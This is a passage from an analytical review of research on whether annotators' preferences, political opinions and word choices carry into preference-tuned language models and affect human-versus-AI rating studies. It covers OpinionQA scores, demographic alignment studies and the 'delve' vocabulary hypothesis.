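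Raters may have based some of those overall choices on task performance and others on tone or layout. A model can rank differently on performance and style. xAI's Grok 3, for example, ranked second of 28 models on task performance but eighth on communication style.

Annotators and raters also tend to judge one item or pair at a time, which hides repetition across a model's work. In Li and colleagues' study, stories written entirely by AI for the same prompt were far more alike than those written entirely by humans, with diversity scores of 0.19 and 0.53 respectively. In two of the AI stories, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. A rater who sees that plot once may find it original, and an annotator may reward it for the same reason. Neither is asked whether the model keeps telling the same story.

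Some raters judge helpfulness, a criterion that annotators also use. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* reports how helpful people found messages about weight loss. The human messages scored slightly higher, by 0.15 standard deviations, so sharing the criterion with annotators did not put the AI ahead in this study. The new batch of AI messages scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the batch from the study's first phase, an improvement about three times the remaining gap.

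*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* had respondents rate the same replies on usefulness, satisfaction and feeling cared for. On a five-point scale, AI replies led by 0.28 points on usefulness, 0.30 on satisfaction and 0.43 on feeling cared for. If the AI's advantage came mainly from annotators and raters sharing an instruction to reward helpfulness, one would expect the largest lead on usefulness. The result fits a shared taste better than a shared instruction, because annotators may reward warmth without being told to.

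The overlap in wording is smaller when a study asks about particular properties. InstructGPT's guidelines had no equivalent of the question about which passage came closer to a named author's style. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) asked participants whether a poem's author was human or AI, so their answers did not directly measure which poem they liked. Its raters came from Ipanel, a survey panel, and the researchers kept only those who answered every comprehension question correctly.

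Raters who look for factual errors can also reach a very different verdict. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on drug treatment, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators each judged the physicians' replies better than the chatbot's in at least 97% of cases. They found wrong information in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's replies and 6% to 17% of the physicians'. A preference for the chatbot's style would have had to be very strong to outweigh that difference in quality.

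*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* shows the effect of the task when the type of rater and the rating questions stay the same. A patient panel judged replies to cancer patients from a chatbot and from physicians. On general patient education, the two did not differ significantly in completeness or trustworthiness. On medical decisions, the panel called 50% of the physicians' replies "mostly trustworthy" and only 12% of the chatbot's. The raters' backgrounds cannot account for this change, so a difference in the quality of the replies is the likelier explanation.

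Raters may also wonder who wrote a text, whereas annotators generally know that they are comparing a model's replies. Li and colleagues told their raters that any story might come from a person or an AI. Porter and Machery's consent page described a study of authorship in poetry, so even participants who were told nothing about who wrote each poem had reason to wonder.

Raters can score a text lower when they suspect that an AI wrote it. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech speakers gave poems an average of 1.6 for imagination when they believed an AI had written them, and 2.5 when they believed a person had. The poems actually written by AI averaged 2.2, and the human ones 2.0. Belief may not have caused the low scores, since people may also assume that a poem they dislike came from an AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found a similar pattern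 for medical replies. Participants rated empathy highest for chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

| Study | Work judged | Raters | What they judged | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* | Weight-loss coaching messages | Study participants | Helpfulness | People, narrowly |
| *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* | Replies to patients' messages | 1,455 survey respondents | Satisfaction, usefulness, feeling cared for | AI |
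| *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* | Replies to patients on a public forum | A large online sample | Empathy, quality, liking, trust, how good the reply was | AI |
| *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* | Replies to cancer patients | A patient panel | Completeness, trustworthiness, empathy | Little difference on education; physicians on medical decisions |
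| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Advice on drug treatment | Beginner, advanced and expert evaluators | Which reply was better; factual errors | Physicians |
| *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* | Czech poems | Native speakers | Liking, imagination | AI on liking; nearly level on imagination |
| *Creating a digital poet* | Poems, in text and audio | 50 adults from Ipanel | Whether the author was human or AI | No question about preference |

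Raters narrowly favored people on helpfulness, the annotators' own criterion, and favored AI on feeling cared for, which the annotators' guidelines did not single out. These results do not clearly fit the idea that shared wording favors AI, but the studies differ in too many other ways to rule out an effect of shared instructions. A proper test would give the same raters the same texts and vary only the question.

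### Suppliers of both annotators and raters

Some suppliers have provided both annotators for training and raters for evaluation. Scale AI and Upwork supplied both for InstructGPT. Mechanical Turk was the main source of Anthropic's training comparisons in 2022, and it also supplied the raters for HANNA, one of the fiction datasets that Marco and colleagues analysed. HANNA contains 960 AI stories and 96 human ones. Different people may have done the two jobs, especially since Anthropic was selective about which workers it invited.

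In a more recent example, Petrova and colleagues at Prolific ranked 28 AI models using judgments from 23,404 of the company's participants in the United States and Britain. The study compares models only with one another, not with human writers. It shows that Prolific recruits raters for AI evaluation, but not that developers train models on its participants' choices. The PRISM dataset comes closer to showing this, because developers can use ratings like the ones it contains for preference training.

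Petrova and colleagues let participants return for several batches and take part in several of the demographic groups they belonged to, so one person could influence many comparisons. The researchers also have a commercial interest in concluding that evaluations need carefully recruited samples, because Prolific sells access to such samples.

### How much shared individuals could change a result

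Annotators among the raters could distort a study's win rate. If 5% of a platform's participants have worked as annotators, a figure assumed for this example, a random sample of 100 raters has about a 99% chance of including at least one, because the chance of including none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

This sounds worrying, but what matters is the annotators' share of the votes. Suppose they choose the model's text 73% of the time and everyone else chooses it 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of raters who like the model's style and raters who are indifferent to it. If f is the share of votes that annotators cast, the expected win rate is

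f × 73% + (1 − f) × 60%

With f at 5%, the result is 60.65%, so the annotators have added about two-thirds of a percentage point. If each of the 100 raters votes once, chance alone typically moves the result by about five points in either direction, so nobody could detect the annotators' contribution. Distinguishing 60.65% from 60% at two standard errors would take roughly 23,000 independent votes.

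The effect grows if annotators vote more often than other raters. If each annotator casts four votes for every one cast by another rater, the annotators' share of the votes rises to about 17% and the win rate to 62.3%. They would have to cast 38% of the votes for the win rate to reach 65%.

The calculation also tends to overstate the effect of shared individuals, because it counts anyone who has ever been an annotator, and a person who annotated for one company did not necessarily shape another company's model. If all 40 or so of InstructGPT's contractors had belonged to a pool the size of Petrova and colleagues' 23,404 participants, a random sample of 100 from it would have included at least one of them about 16% of the time. On average, the contractors would have raised the win rate by about 0.02 points.

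Researchers could remove even this small effect by asking raters about past annotation work and leaving out those who report it, but the remaining raters may still share the annotators' taste. If all of them do, the win rate in the example is 73%, a rise of 13 points, which is 20 times the effect of having annotators as 5% of the sample. If only half do, the rise is 6.5 points, still ten times that effect.

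Some evidence suggests that the composition of a rater pool matters on this scale. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

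A study whose raters were mostly under 35 would therefore have overstated Magistral Medium's appeal even if none of them had ever annotated for Mistral. The votes alone cannot show whether the model appeals to younger people because younger people trained it. Checking this would require knowing the ages of Mistral's annotators and comparing their choices with those of older people on the same replies.

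## Do tuned models share their annotators' opinions?

Preference training might pass on annotators' opinions as well as their taste in prose. Opinions are easier to check, because polling organisations have already surveyed thousands of people and recorded their age, income and politics. If a tuned model answers poll questions the way its annotators would, training can evidently transfer the traits of a particular pool of annotators, and their taste might transfer too.

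Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans, conducted between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, privacy, family life and religion. They put the questions to nine base and tuned models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, and compared each model's answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people, or people with a family income below $30,000.

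### How OpinionQA scores a model

People in any group give a range of answers to a poll question. To get a comparable range from a model, Santurkar and colleagues showed it the question with lettered answers and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. The score for one question is

1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's. W is the smallest amount of movement that would turn one set of percentages into the other, counting both how much moves and how many steps along the scale it goes. A model's score for a group is the average over all questions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

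Counting steps matters because the answers have an order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" gets 0.67 and one that answers "not at all" gets 0. The table uses invented numbers to show a more typical case, in which the group is divided.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
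| Model that always gives the group's favourite answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Model that always gives the group's least popular answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that always gives the group's most common answer is one unit away from the group, because 30% of its probability would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps to match the group's answers. A model that answers at random gets a higher score. A low score can therefore mean either that a model's views differ from the group's or that it gives one answer where the group gives several.

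### Closer to liberals, but further from everyone

By this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public than any of the nine models was. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change.

The base models resembled one another and were closest in opinion to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Several of OpenAI's tuned models were instead closest to liberal, well-educated and higher-income people. The change is clearest in text-davinci-003, the most recent of them.

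| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.790 | 0.698 | −0.092 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.784 | 0.702 | −0.082 |
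| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.781 | 0.705 | −0.076 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model was further than the base model from every group in the table, though it moved away from liberals least. The differences between groups are small. The gap of 0.060 between liberals and very conservative people is 0.18 of a step on a four-answer question, and the gap between the highest and lowest income groups is about 0.05 of a step.

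On religion, however, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives than to liberals. Within each trait, such as income, education or ideology, the group the model matched best overall was often not its best match on individual topics. It was the best match on only 57.5% of topics, averaged across traits.

### Testing the match with OpenAI's contractors

Santurkar and colleagues observed that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resemble the contractors who trained InstructGPT, whom they describe as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. They also noted that people over 65, whose opinions the models generally matched poorly, were almost absent from OpenAI's team. They did not claim this proves that the contractors' opinions passed into the model. In a footnote, they said they could not conclude that their method recovers the mix of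 people who trained the models, because OpenAI has not published who annotated for its commercial products.

The match holds for some traits and not for others.

| Trait | Contractors who answered OpenAI's survey | Scores for text-davinci-003 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | About 90% had a degree | Rise from 0.684 (less than high school) to 0.716 (postgraduate) | Good |
| Age | 74% under 35, none 65 or over | Between 0.696 and 0.702 for all ages | Poor |
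| Nationality | 17% American | The polls cover only people in the US | Not testable |
| Politics, income, religion | Not reported | Highest for liberals, higher incomes and agnostics | Not testable |

Education fits best, because the order of the education groups reversed between the two models. The base model, davinci, was closest to the opinions of people who had not finished high school (0.801) and furthest from those of postgraduates (0.775).

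People aged 18 to 29 scored higher than those aged 65 or over with both models, but their lead almost disappeared between davinci (0.795 against 0.770) and text-davinci-003 (0.700 against 0.698). If young contractors had passed on their opinions, the lead should have grown.

The biggest obstacle is that most of the contractors who answered the survey were not American, and a Filipino or Bangladeshi freelancer may not share the opinions of an Asian American. Asian Americans scored highest of the racial groups with text-davinci-003, at 0.707, but Hispanic Americans followed at 0.705. White Americans, who belong to the other ethnic group that Santurkar and colleagues mention, came fourth of five at 0.698. Non-citizens scored 0.705 and citizens 0.700. The survey covered only 19 people, and differences this small would be weak evidence even if it had covered the whole team.

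The most striking change is in politics and income, but nobody published either for the contractors. Freelancers in Manila or Dhaka probably did not earn six figures in US dollars. OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco may better fit the description of liberal, educated and well paid. They wrote the guidelines and picked contractors partly for agreeing with them about sensitive content. Nobody has published a survey of the researchers' opinions either.

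Another weakness of comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 is that some of the difference between them may have existed before any tuning. In their list of models, Santurkar and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a different base model, code-davinci-002. They did not test that base model.

They also list text-davinci-002 as tuned on human-written answers and mention no comparisons between responses. It already scored 0.767 for liberals and 0.734 for very conservative people, a gap more than half as large as text-davinci-003's. If the list is right, much of the political lean appeared without preference training. The writers' own opinions may have influenced the model through their answers, but that would be different from annotators' choices shaping a reward model.

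The smallest model in OpenAI's tuned series, text-ada-001, was closer to conservatives (0.707) than to liberals (0.696), and closer to high school graduates than to postgraduates. The company's tuning therefore did not always produce the same lean, though a small model may learn less from its training.

AI21's tuned model is often cited as a counterexample because Santurkar and colleagues found that it behaved much like the base models. It was still closest to moderates and people with low incomes. But the detailed scores show a smaller change in the same direction as OpenAI's. AI21's base model scored 0.019 higher for very conservative people than for liberals, while its tuned model scored 0.010 higher for liberals. This change of 0.029 is half the 0.058 difference between OpenAI's two models. AI21's annotators are unknown, and the company may not have used preference training for this model,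 so the result fits several explanations.

A developer could test the claim directly by having its annotators answer the poll questions before they start work, then comparing their answers with the model's before and after tuning. Researchers can also control who the annotators are by tuning models on the choices of selected groups.

### Other sources of a model's opinions

Text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer. When asked about Joe Biden, it gave more than 99% to approval. As the invented example shows, concentrating probability in this way lowers a model's score with any divided group, even when the model picks the group's most common answer. This probably explains much of the drop in every row of the table.

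The model's collapse onto one answer does not by itself explain why it moved away from liberals least. Santurkar and colleagues checked this by replacing each political group's range of answers with its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, so its lean was not only a by-product of the scoring.

The answer is less clear for education and income, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question also scores higher with groups whose members agree with one another. For example, a group that answers 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% on the scale above has the same most common answer as the group in the table, but a model that always gives that answer scores 0.87 with it instead of 0.67. If graduates agree with one another on Pew's questions more than other people do, they would rank higher for that reason alone.

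Models also get opinions from their pretraining text. This plausibly explains why the base models were similar, since they came from two companies but learned from similar snapshots of the internet. It explains the changes after tuning less well, except where the tuned model was built on a different base model.

Developers' rules may matter as much as annotators' views. A rule against demeaning minorities, for example, could lead annotators of any politics to reward replies that resemble liberal answers in a Pew poll. But rules don't fully determine what a model says. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow forbade it to claim opinions, yet Santurkar and colleagues cite a reply in which it said that the death penalty shouldn't exist. In their own test, most of the answers came from models whose developers had encouraged them to stay neutral on contentious issues, but text-davinci-003 gave only 2% of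 its probability to refusing.

### The opinions of reward models

A reward model should show annotators' influence more directly than a language model does, because developers train it to predict annotators' choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied OpinionQA to several reward models. The researchers had each model score every possible answer to a question, turned the scores into a distribution over the answers, and compared that with each demographic group's answers.

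The groups came out in much the same order for every reward model. If each model had absorbed the opinions of its own annotators, and those annotators came from different pools, the order would probably vary more. The similarity suggests a cause common to the reward models. That cause could still be the annotators, since developers may train on the same public preference data or hire similar people. It could also be similar base models, similar guidelines, or how agreement within a group affects its score.

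### Newer models as judges of text

In several recent studies, models judge short texts instead of answering poll questions, for instance by rating how offensive a Reddit comment is. The studies compare the models' judgements with those of people who judged the same texts for a research dataset. These people were not the models' annotators, so the studies can show whose judgements a model resembles but not how it came to resemble them.

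*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. The models rated how polite workplace emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive comments were, on five-point scales. 971 people had supplied 43,402 ratings of the same texts. Eleven of the models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, which allows a cleaner comparison of base and tuned models than Santurkar and colleagues had. The paper uses the same score as OpinionQA.

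When the models weren't told whose view to take, they were on average closest to White and college-educated participants. They matched men and women about equally. The gap between White and Black participants averaged 0.089 (just over a third of a step on the scale) for base models and 0.047 (about a fifth of a step) for tuned models.

Part of this gap arises because there were fewer Black and Asian participants, and often only one of them had rated a given text. Suppose White and Black people both split evenly between "not offensive" and the next rating up, and a base model predicts that split. The model scores 1 when compared with a large number of White participants, but 0.875 when compared with a single Black participant, who can choose only one of the two ratings. The resulting gap of 0.125 is larger than the one the study measured, even though the two groups have identical views.

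A model that puts all its probability on one of those two ratings scores 0.875 on average against either group, so the number of participants doesn't affect its score. Tuned models are much closer to this second kind because they tend to concentrate their probability on one or two ratings, while base models spread theirs widely.

Occhipinti and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by density matching. For every text, they kept one randomly chosen rating from each group and recalculated the scores, then averaged the results over 20 draws. Most of the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps shrank too, but every tuned model remained closer to White than to Black participants, and only two reversed their order on education. A second check, based only on whether a model's top rating matched the group's most common one, gave a similar result. The order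 of the racial groups therefore seems to be a real property of the tuned models, although the size of the gap remains uncertain.

The base models' racial gap mostly disappeared under the same controls. Tuning may have created the gap, but the base models may also have shown little gap because they were worse at the task. They scored 0.077 lower on average, and a model that misjudges the texts has little chance to match one group's opinions more closely than another's. Instruction-tuned models have also usually gone through several kinds of training, and learning from annotators' choices is only one of them.

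The lean towards graduates depended on the task. All 12 tuned models were closest to college graduates on politeness, but nine were closest to people with a high school education or less on offensiveness. A general tendency to match educated annotators' opinions would not obviously produce that reversal.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) is one of two studies of commercial models that also found a gap between White and Black participants. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual participants, which avoids the problem of comparing groups of different sizes. On a five-point scale, the models' ratings were further from those of Black participants than from those of White participants, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. Schäfer and colleagues call these effects small and found no clear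 default persona. The models' politeness ratings were also further from those of people without a high school diploma, but only 76 of the 11,151 ratings came from such people.

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on five datasets with about 220,000 labels. The gap between White and Black participants was the only demographic difference that appeared in all five datasets. GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated more strongly with White participants' ratings than with Black participants' ratings, by 0.05 to 0.25 depending on the dataset. The three studies overlap, however, because they all used ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset whose participants came from Prolific.

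Other features of the labelling explained more of the variation than demographics did. The models agreed less with participants on texts that divided people, and more with participants who shared their group's typical view. They also agreed more with people who tended to find texts more offensive than others did, whatever their background. Alipour and colleagues expected this, since developers tune models to discourage offensive content. A company's policy could therefore make a model resemble some people more than others, even if none of those people took part in its training.

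Among these newer results, those on age best fit the idea that young annotators influenced the models. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, the base models were generally closest to the oldest participants, while most of the tuned models were closest to the youngest. Schäfer and colleagues found that, on offensiveness, a model's distance from a participant grew by about 0.01 points per year of age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. But they found no such trend for politeness, and in Occhipinti and colleagues' study the closest age group changed from task to task. The ages of these models' annotators are also unknown.

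Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, suspect that the cause lies earlier, in the text that models first learn from. They studied cases where one of four small tuned models from Meta and Alibaba gave a label that no participant had chosen. In most of their comparisons, the models were least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. About 22% of those men and 29% of those women were among the quarter of participants closest to the model.

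Lai and colleagues argue that models from two companies would be unlikely to agree so closely unless they had learned from similar text. But the researchers did not test base models, so they could not separate the effect of that text from the effect of tuning. Their method also reduces each model and participant to three numbers, which may make different models look more alike than they are.

### Can a model stand in for another pool?

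If models could imitate different groups of people, researchers could test for overlap cheaply by asking one model to judge the same texts in the role of several kinds of rater. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its opinions somewhat closer to that group's, but it still matched some groups better than others.

Occhipinti and colleagues' results are more discouraging. Telling a base model to answer as a member of a group generally helped it match that group's ratings. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black participant moved it further from the ratings of actual Black participants, by 0.033 on average and 0.074 on offensiveness. Black participants found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the tuned models raised their offensiveness ratings by 0.080. The tuned models also raised these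 ratings by 0.039 when told to answer as a woman, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. A simulated second pool could therefore show a difference in taste that real people don't have.

### From shared opinions to votes

Even a model that had absorbed its annotators' politics might gain little from it when competing with a human writer, because views on gun control have no obvious bearing on whether a rater prefers one poem or message of sympathy to another. Santurkar and colleagues also leave open whether a model that leans one way in multiple-choice answers does the same in ordinary conversation.

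When Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models by raters' votes, the ranks shifted less with raters' politics than with their age. If raters strongly favoured models whose answers matched their own opinions, political groups should have disagreed more than they did. But the 28 models' answers may have reflected much the same opinions, leaving raters little to disagree about. Including human writers with a wider range of views would make for a stronger test, particularly if they and the models wrote about contested subjects.

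## Can a model's favourite words be traced to its annotators?

Raters see a model's vocabulary more directly than its answers to opinion polls. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. ChatGPT uses these words more than human scientists do, and one popular explanation is that it learned them from its annotators.

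### The "delve" hypothesis

One possible explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" is that the word is more common in the English of countries where companies hire annotators, such as Nigeria, and that annotators reward words that are ordinary to them. *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) credits this explanation to Alex Hern, who wrote about outsourced African labour in *The Guardian* in April 2024.

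If this is right, the words should not raise a model's scores from raters in other countries. The American and British raters in the fiction studies would have no reason to share a Nigerian taste for "delve", and might dislike it.

The claim about Nigerian usage has only weak support. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had spread through biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when it rewrote abstracts. They searched for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and did not find them especially common in any variety.

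Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian as in American writing, but this is based on only five occurrences in 400,782 Nigerian word pairs, against 22 in about seven million American ones. Five is more than the one or so expected at the American rate, but one or two writers could have supplied them all.

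### Llama before and after a vendor left Nigeria

Chooi also tested whether Nigerian annotators influenced Meta's Llama models. In March 2024, Scale AI cut off Nigerian workers' access to Remotasks, its annotation platform. The test therefore assumes that Nigerians helped to tune Llama 2, released in July 2023, but not Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Meta hasn't confirmed this, and even its use of Scale AI for these models is inferred.

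Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same prompts, counted every pair of adjacent words, and compared the counts with those from samples of Nigerian and American English. Chooi measured the differences using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two texts use word pairs in identical proportions and 1 when they have none in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | American minus Nigerian |
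|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Tuning moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both Nigerian and American English. Llama 2 moved 0.0033 further from the American sample than from the Nigerian one, and Llama 3.1 moved 0.0016 further from the Nigerian sample than from the American one. Chooi nevertheless concludes that tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. The differences are tiny, and Chooi gives no margin of error for them.

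Even before any annotator had influenced them, the base models were closer to the Nigerian sample, although they had learned mostly from an internet dominated by American English. The two samples probably contain different kinds of writing. Word pairs typical of the American sample and of tuned Llama 3.1 included "do you", "i was" and "and then", which suggest stories or conversation. Pairs typical of the Nigerian sample and of tuned Llama 2 included "should be" and "such as", which suggest reports or essays. Chooi acknowledges that this difference in the kind of writing might explain the result better than national style does.

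Tuned Llama 2 avoided contractions, writing "it is" where tuned Llama 3.1 wrote "it's". Chooi connects this with the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, but the difference could equally have come from Meta changing the example answers it used in tuning. Kenyan and Pakistani workers lost access to Remotasks at the same time as Nigerians, so even if the cut-off did affect the models, the effect could not be attributed to Nigerian workers alone. Chooi suggests checking whether the models' similarity to Kenyan English also changed while their similarity to Philippine English did not, since workers in the Philippines kept their access.

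"Delve" itself fits the hypothesis badly. The number of pairs containing it rose from 1 in base Llama 2 to 7 in the tuned version, and from 2 to 12 for Llama 3.1, in samples of roughly equal size. Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, used the word more. Chooi considers the counts too small to settle the matter, but they aren't evidence that "delve" needed Nigerian annotators to spread.

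### Which words Llama gained

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified words that a tuned model uses more often than its base model, then tested whether people resembling annotators prefer text containing those words.

They began with 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before AI writing was widespread, and dropped those shorter than 40 words, which left 9,853. They cut each abstract in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, continue from the first half. GPT-4o then removed repeated sentences and stray comments, leaving about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

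Juzek and Ward then compared how often each word occurred per million words, grouping forms such as "delve" and "delves" together. From the percentage increase they calculated a score for each word:

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_Instruct(w) − f_Base(w)) / f_Base(w)

Here f is the number of occurrences per million words. A text's score is the sum of the scores of its words.

| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase | Score per use |
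|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 8.34 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 4.79 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 2.83 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 2.59 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1,477% | 1.48 |

An abstract that uses "underscore" twice and "necessitate" once would score 2 × 2.83 + 1.48 = 7.14, plus small amounts for more common words. The word "of", for example, rose by only 2% and adds 0.002.

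A frequency of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in everything Base wrote, so the largest percentages are unreliable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on that subject where Base did not. The list as a whole is more reliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the scientists did in the real second halves. The list also includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research identified as typical of AI prose.

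Something in Llama's tuning therefore changed its vocabulary, but preference training was only part of that tuning. Meta had also trained Instruct to follow instructions, use software tools and avoid harmful output. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of particular words. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions work by Liu that also points to preference training. In that work, imitating example answers preserved the variety of a model's output, while direct preference optimization reduced it. Less varied output does not necessarily mean that a model has new favourite words, though. A researcher could separate the effects of the training stages by counting the same words after each one, using a model whose developer has released the intermediate versions.

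Some of the increase may also come from how the two models handle the prompt. Base continues the text, while Instruct responds to it as an assignment and may write a different part of the paper. "Firstly", "secondly" and "generalizability" all rose steeply, and one would expect these words in a discussion of a study's limitations.

### Do people like annotators prefer these words?

To make the test pairs, Juzek and Ward reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They kept those of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words, including "delve", because readers might recognise them. From the remaining 8,710, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score, adjusting two for length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring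 ones 1.7.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. Nine in ten lived in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. Each saw 20 pairs of abstracts and chose the one they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the participants, of whom 11 completed too few items, 158 failed attention checks and 18 answered too fast to have read the texts. The other 213 supplied 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the richer version.

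Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, with a probability below 1% that chance alone would produce it. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although the ratings came from only 213 people judging 30 pairs. They also ran a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, but they report its significance from a comparison with zero instead of with 50%, which would be an even split. The standard error implied by their figures is about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Preferences varied by about eight points from one pair to another, and 30 pairs are too few to average that out. The preference may well exist, but a new set of abstracts could plausibly show none.

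Even a preference this small could matter after optimisation. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, with β at 0.1 and full optimisation, a 52.4% preference would make a model write the richer version about 2.6 times as often as the plainer one. Optimisation also magnifies the uncertainty, so the preference's 95% range of about 49% to 55% corresponds to anything from slightly fewer rich versions than plain ones to nine times as many.

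By comparison, "underscore" alone became 29 times as common in Instruct. A 52.4% preference would produce an increase that large only if β were about 0.03. That is possible, since 0.1 was only an illustration, but the measured preference does not by itself explain the size of the change. Participants also never compared Instruct's prose with the base model's, because both versions in each pair came from Instruct.

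"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word in the comparison, yet participants chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% otherwise. Juzek and Ward noticed this after collecting the data and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. If it did, the participants are an imperfect substitute for the annotators who tuned Llama. Otherwise, people like Llama's annotators don't favour the word whose use increased most.

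### What a second group of readers would add

Juzek and Ward did not give the same pairs to readers in Europe or North America, so the 52.4% preference could be specific to annotators in Africa and Asia or shared by nearly everyone who reads English. They discuss several possible causes but leave it to future research to decide between them. Each cause would affect later evaluations differently.

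One is dialect or region, as Hern proposed, in which case the words would do little for a model with American and British raters.

Age is another possible explanation. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before language models existed. Models may have picked up younger people's English and exaggerated it. If so, young raters in any country would like these words more than older raters would.

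The task itself may also be the cause. People who skim unfamiliar text for pay may treat certain words as a sign of quality, because words are quicker to check than content. If so, raters who skim would do this wherever they live, and a crowdwork study would share the bias even if none of its participants resembled the annotators. Juzek and Ward's participants earned about $15 an hour, so their experiment didn't reproduce the low pay and time pressure that many annotators face.

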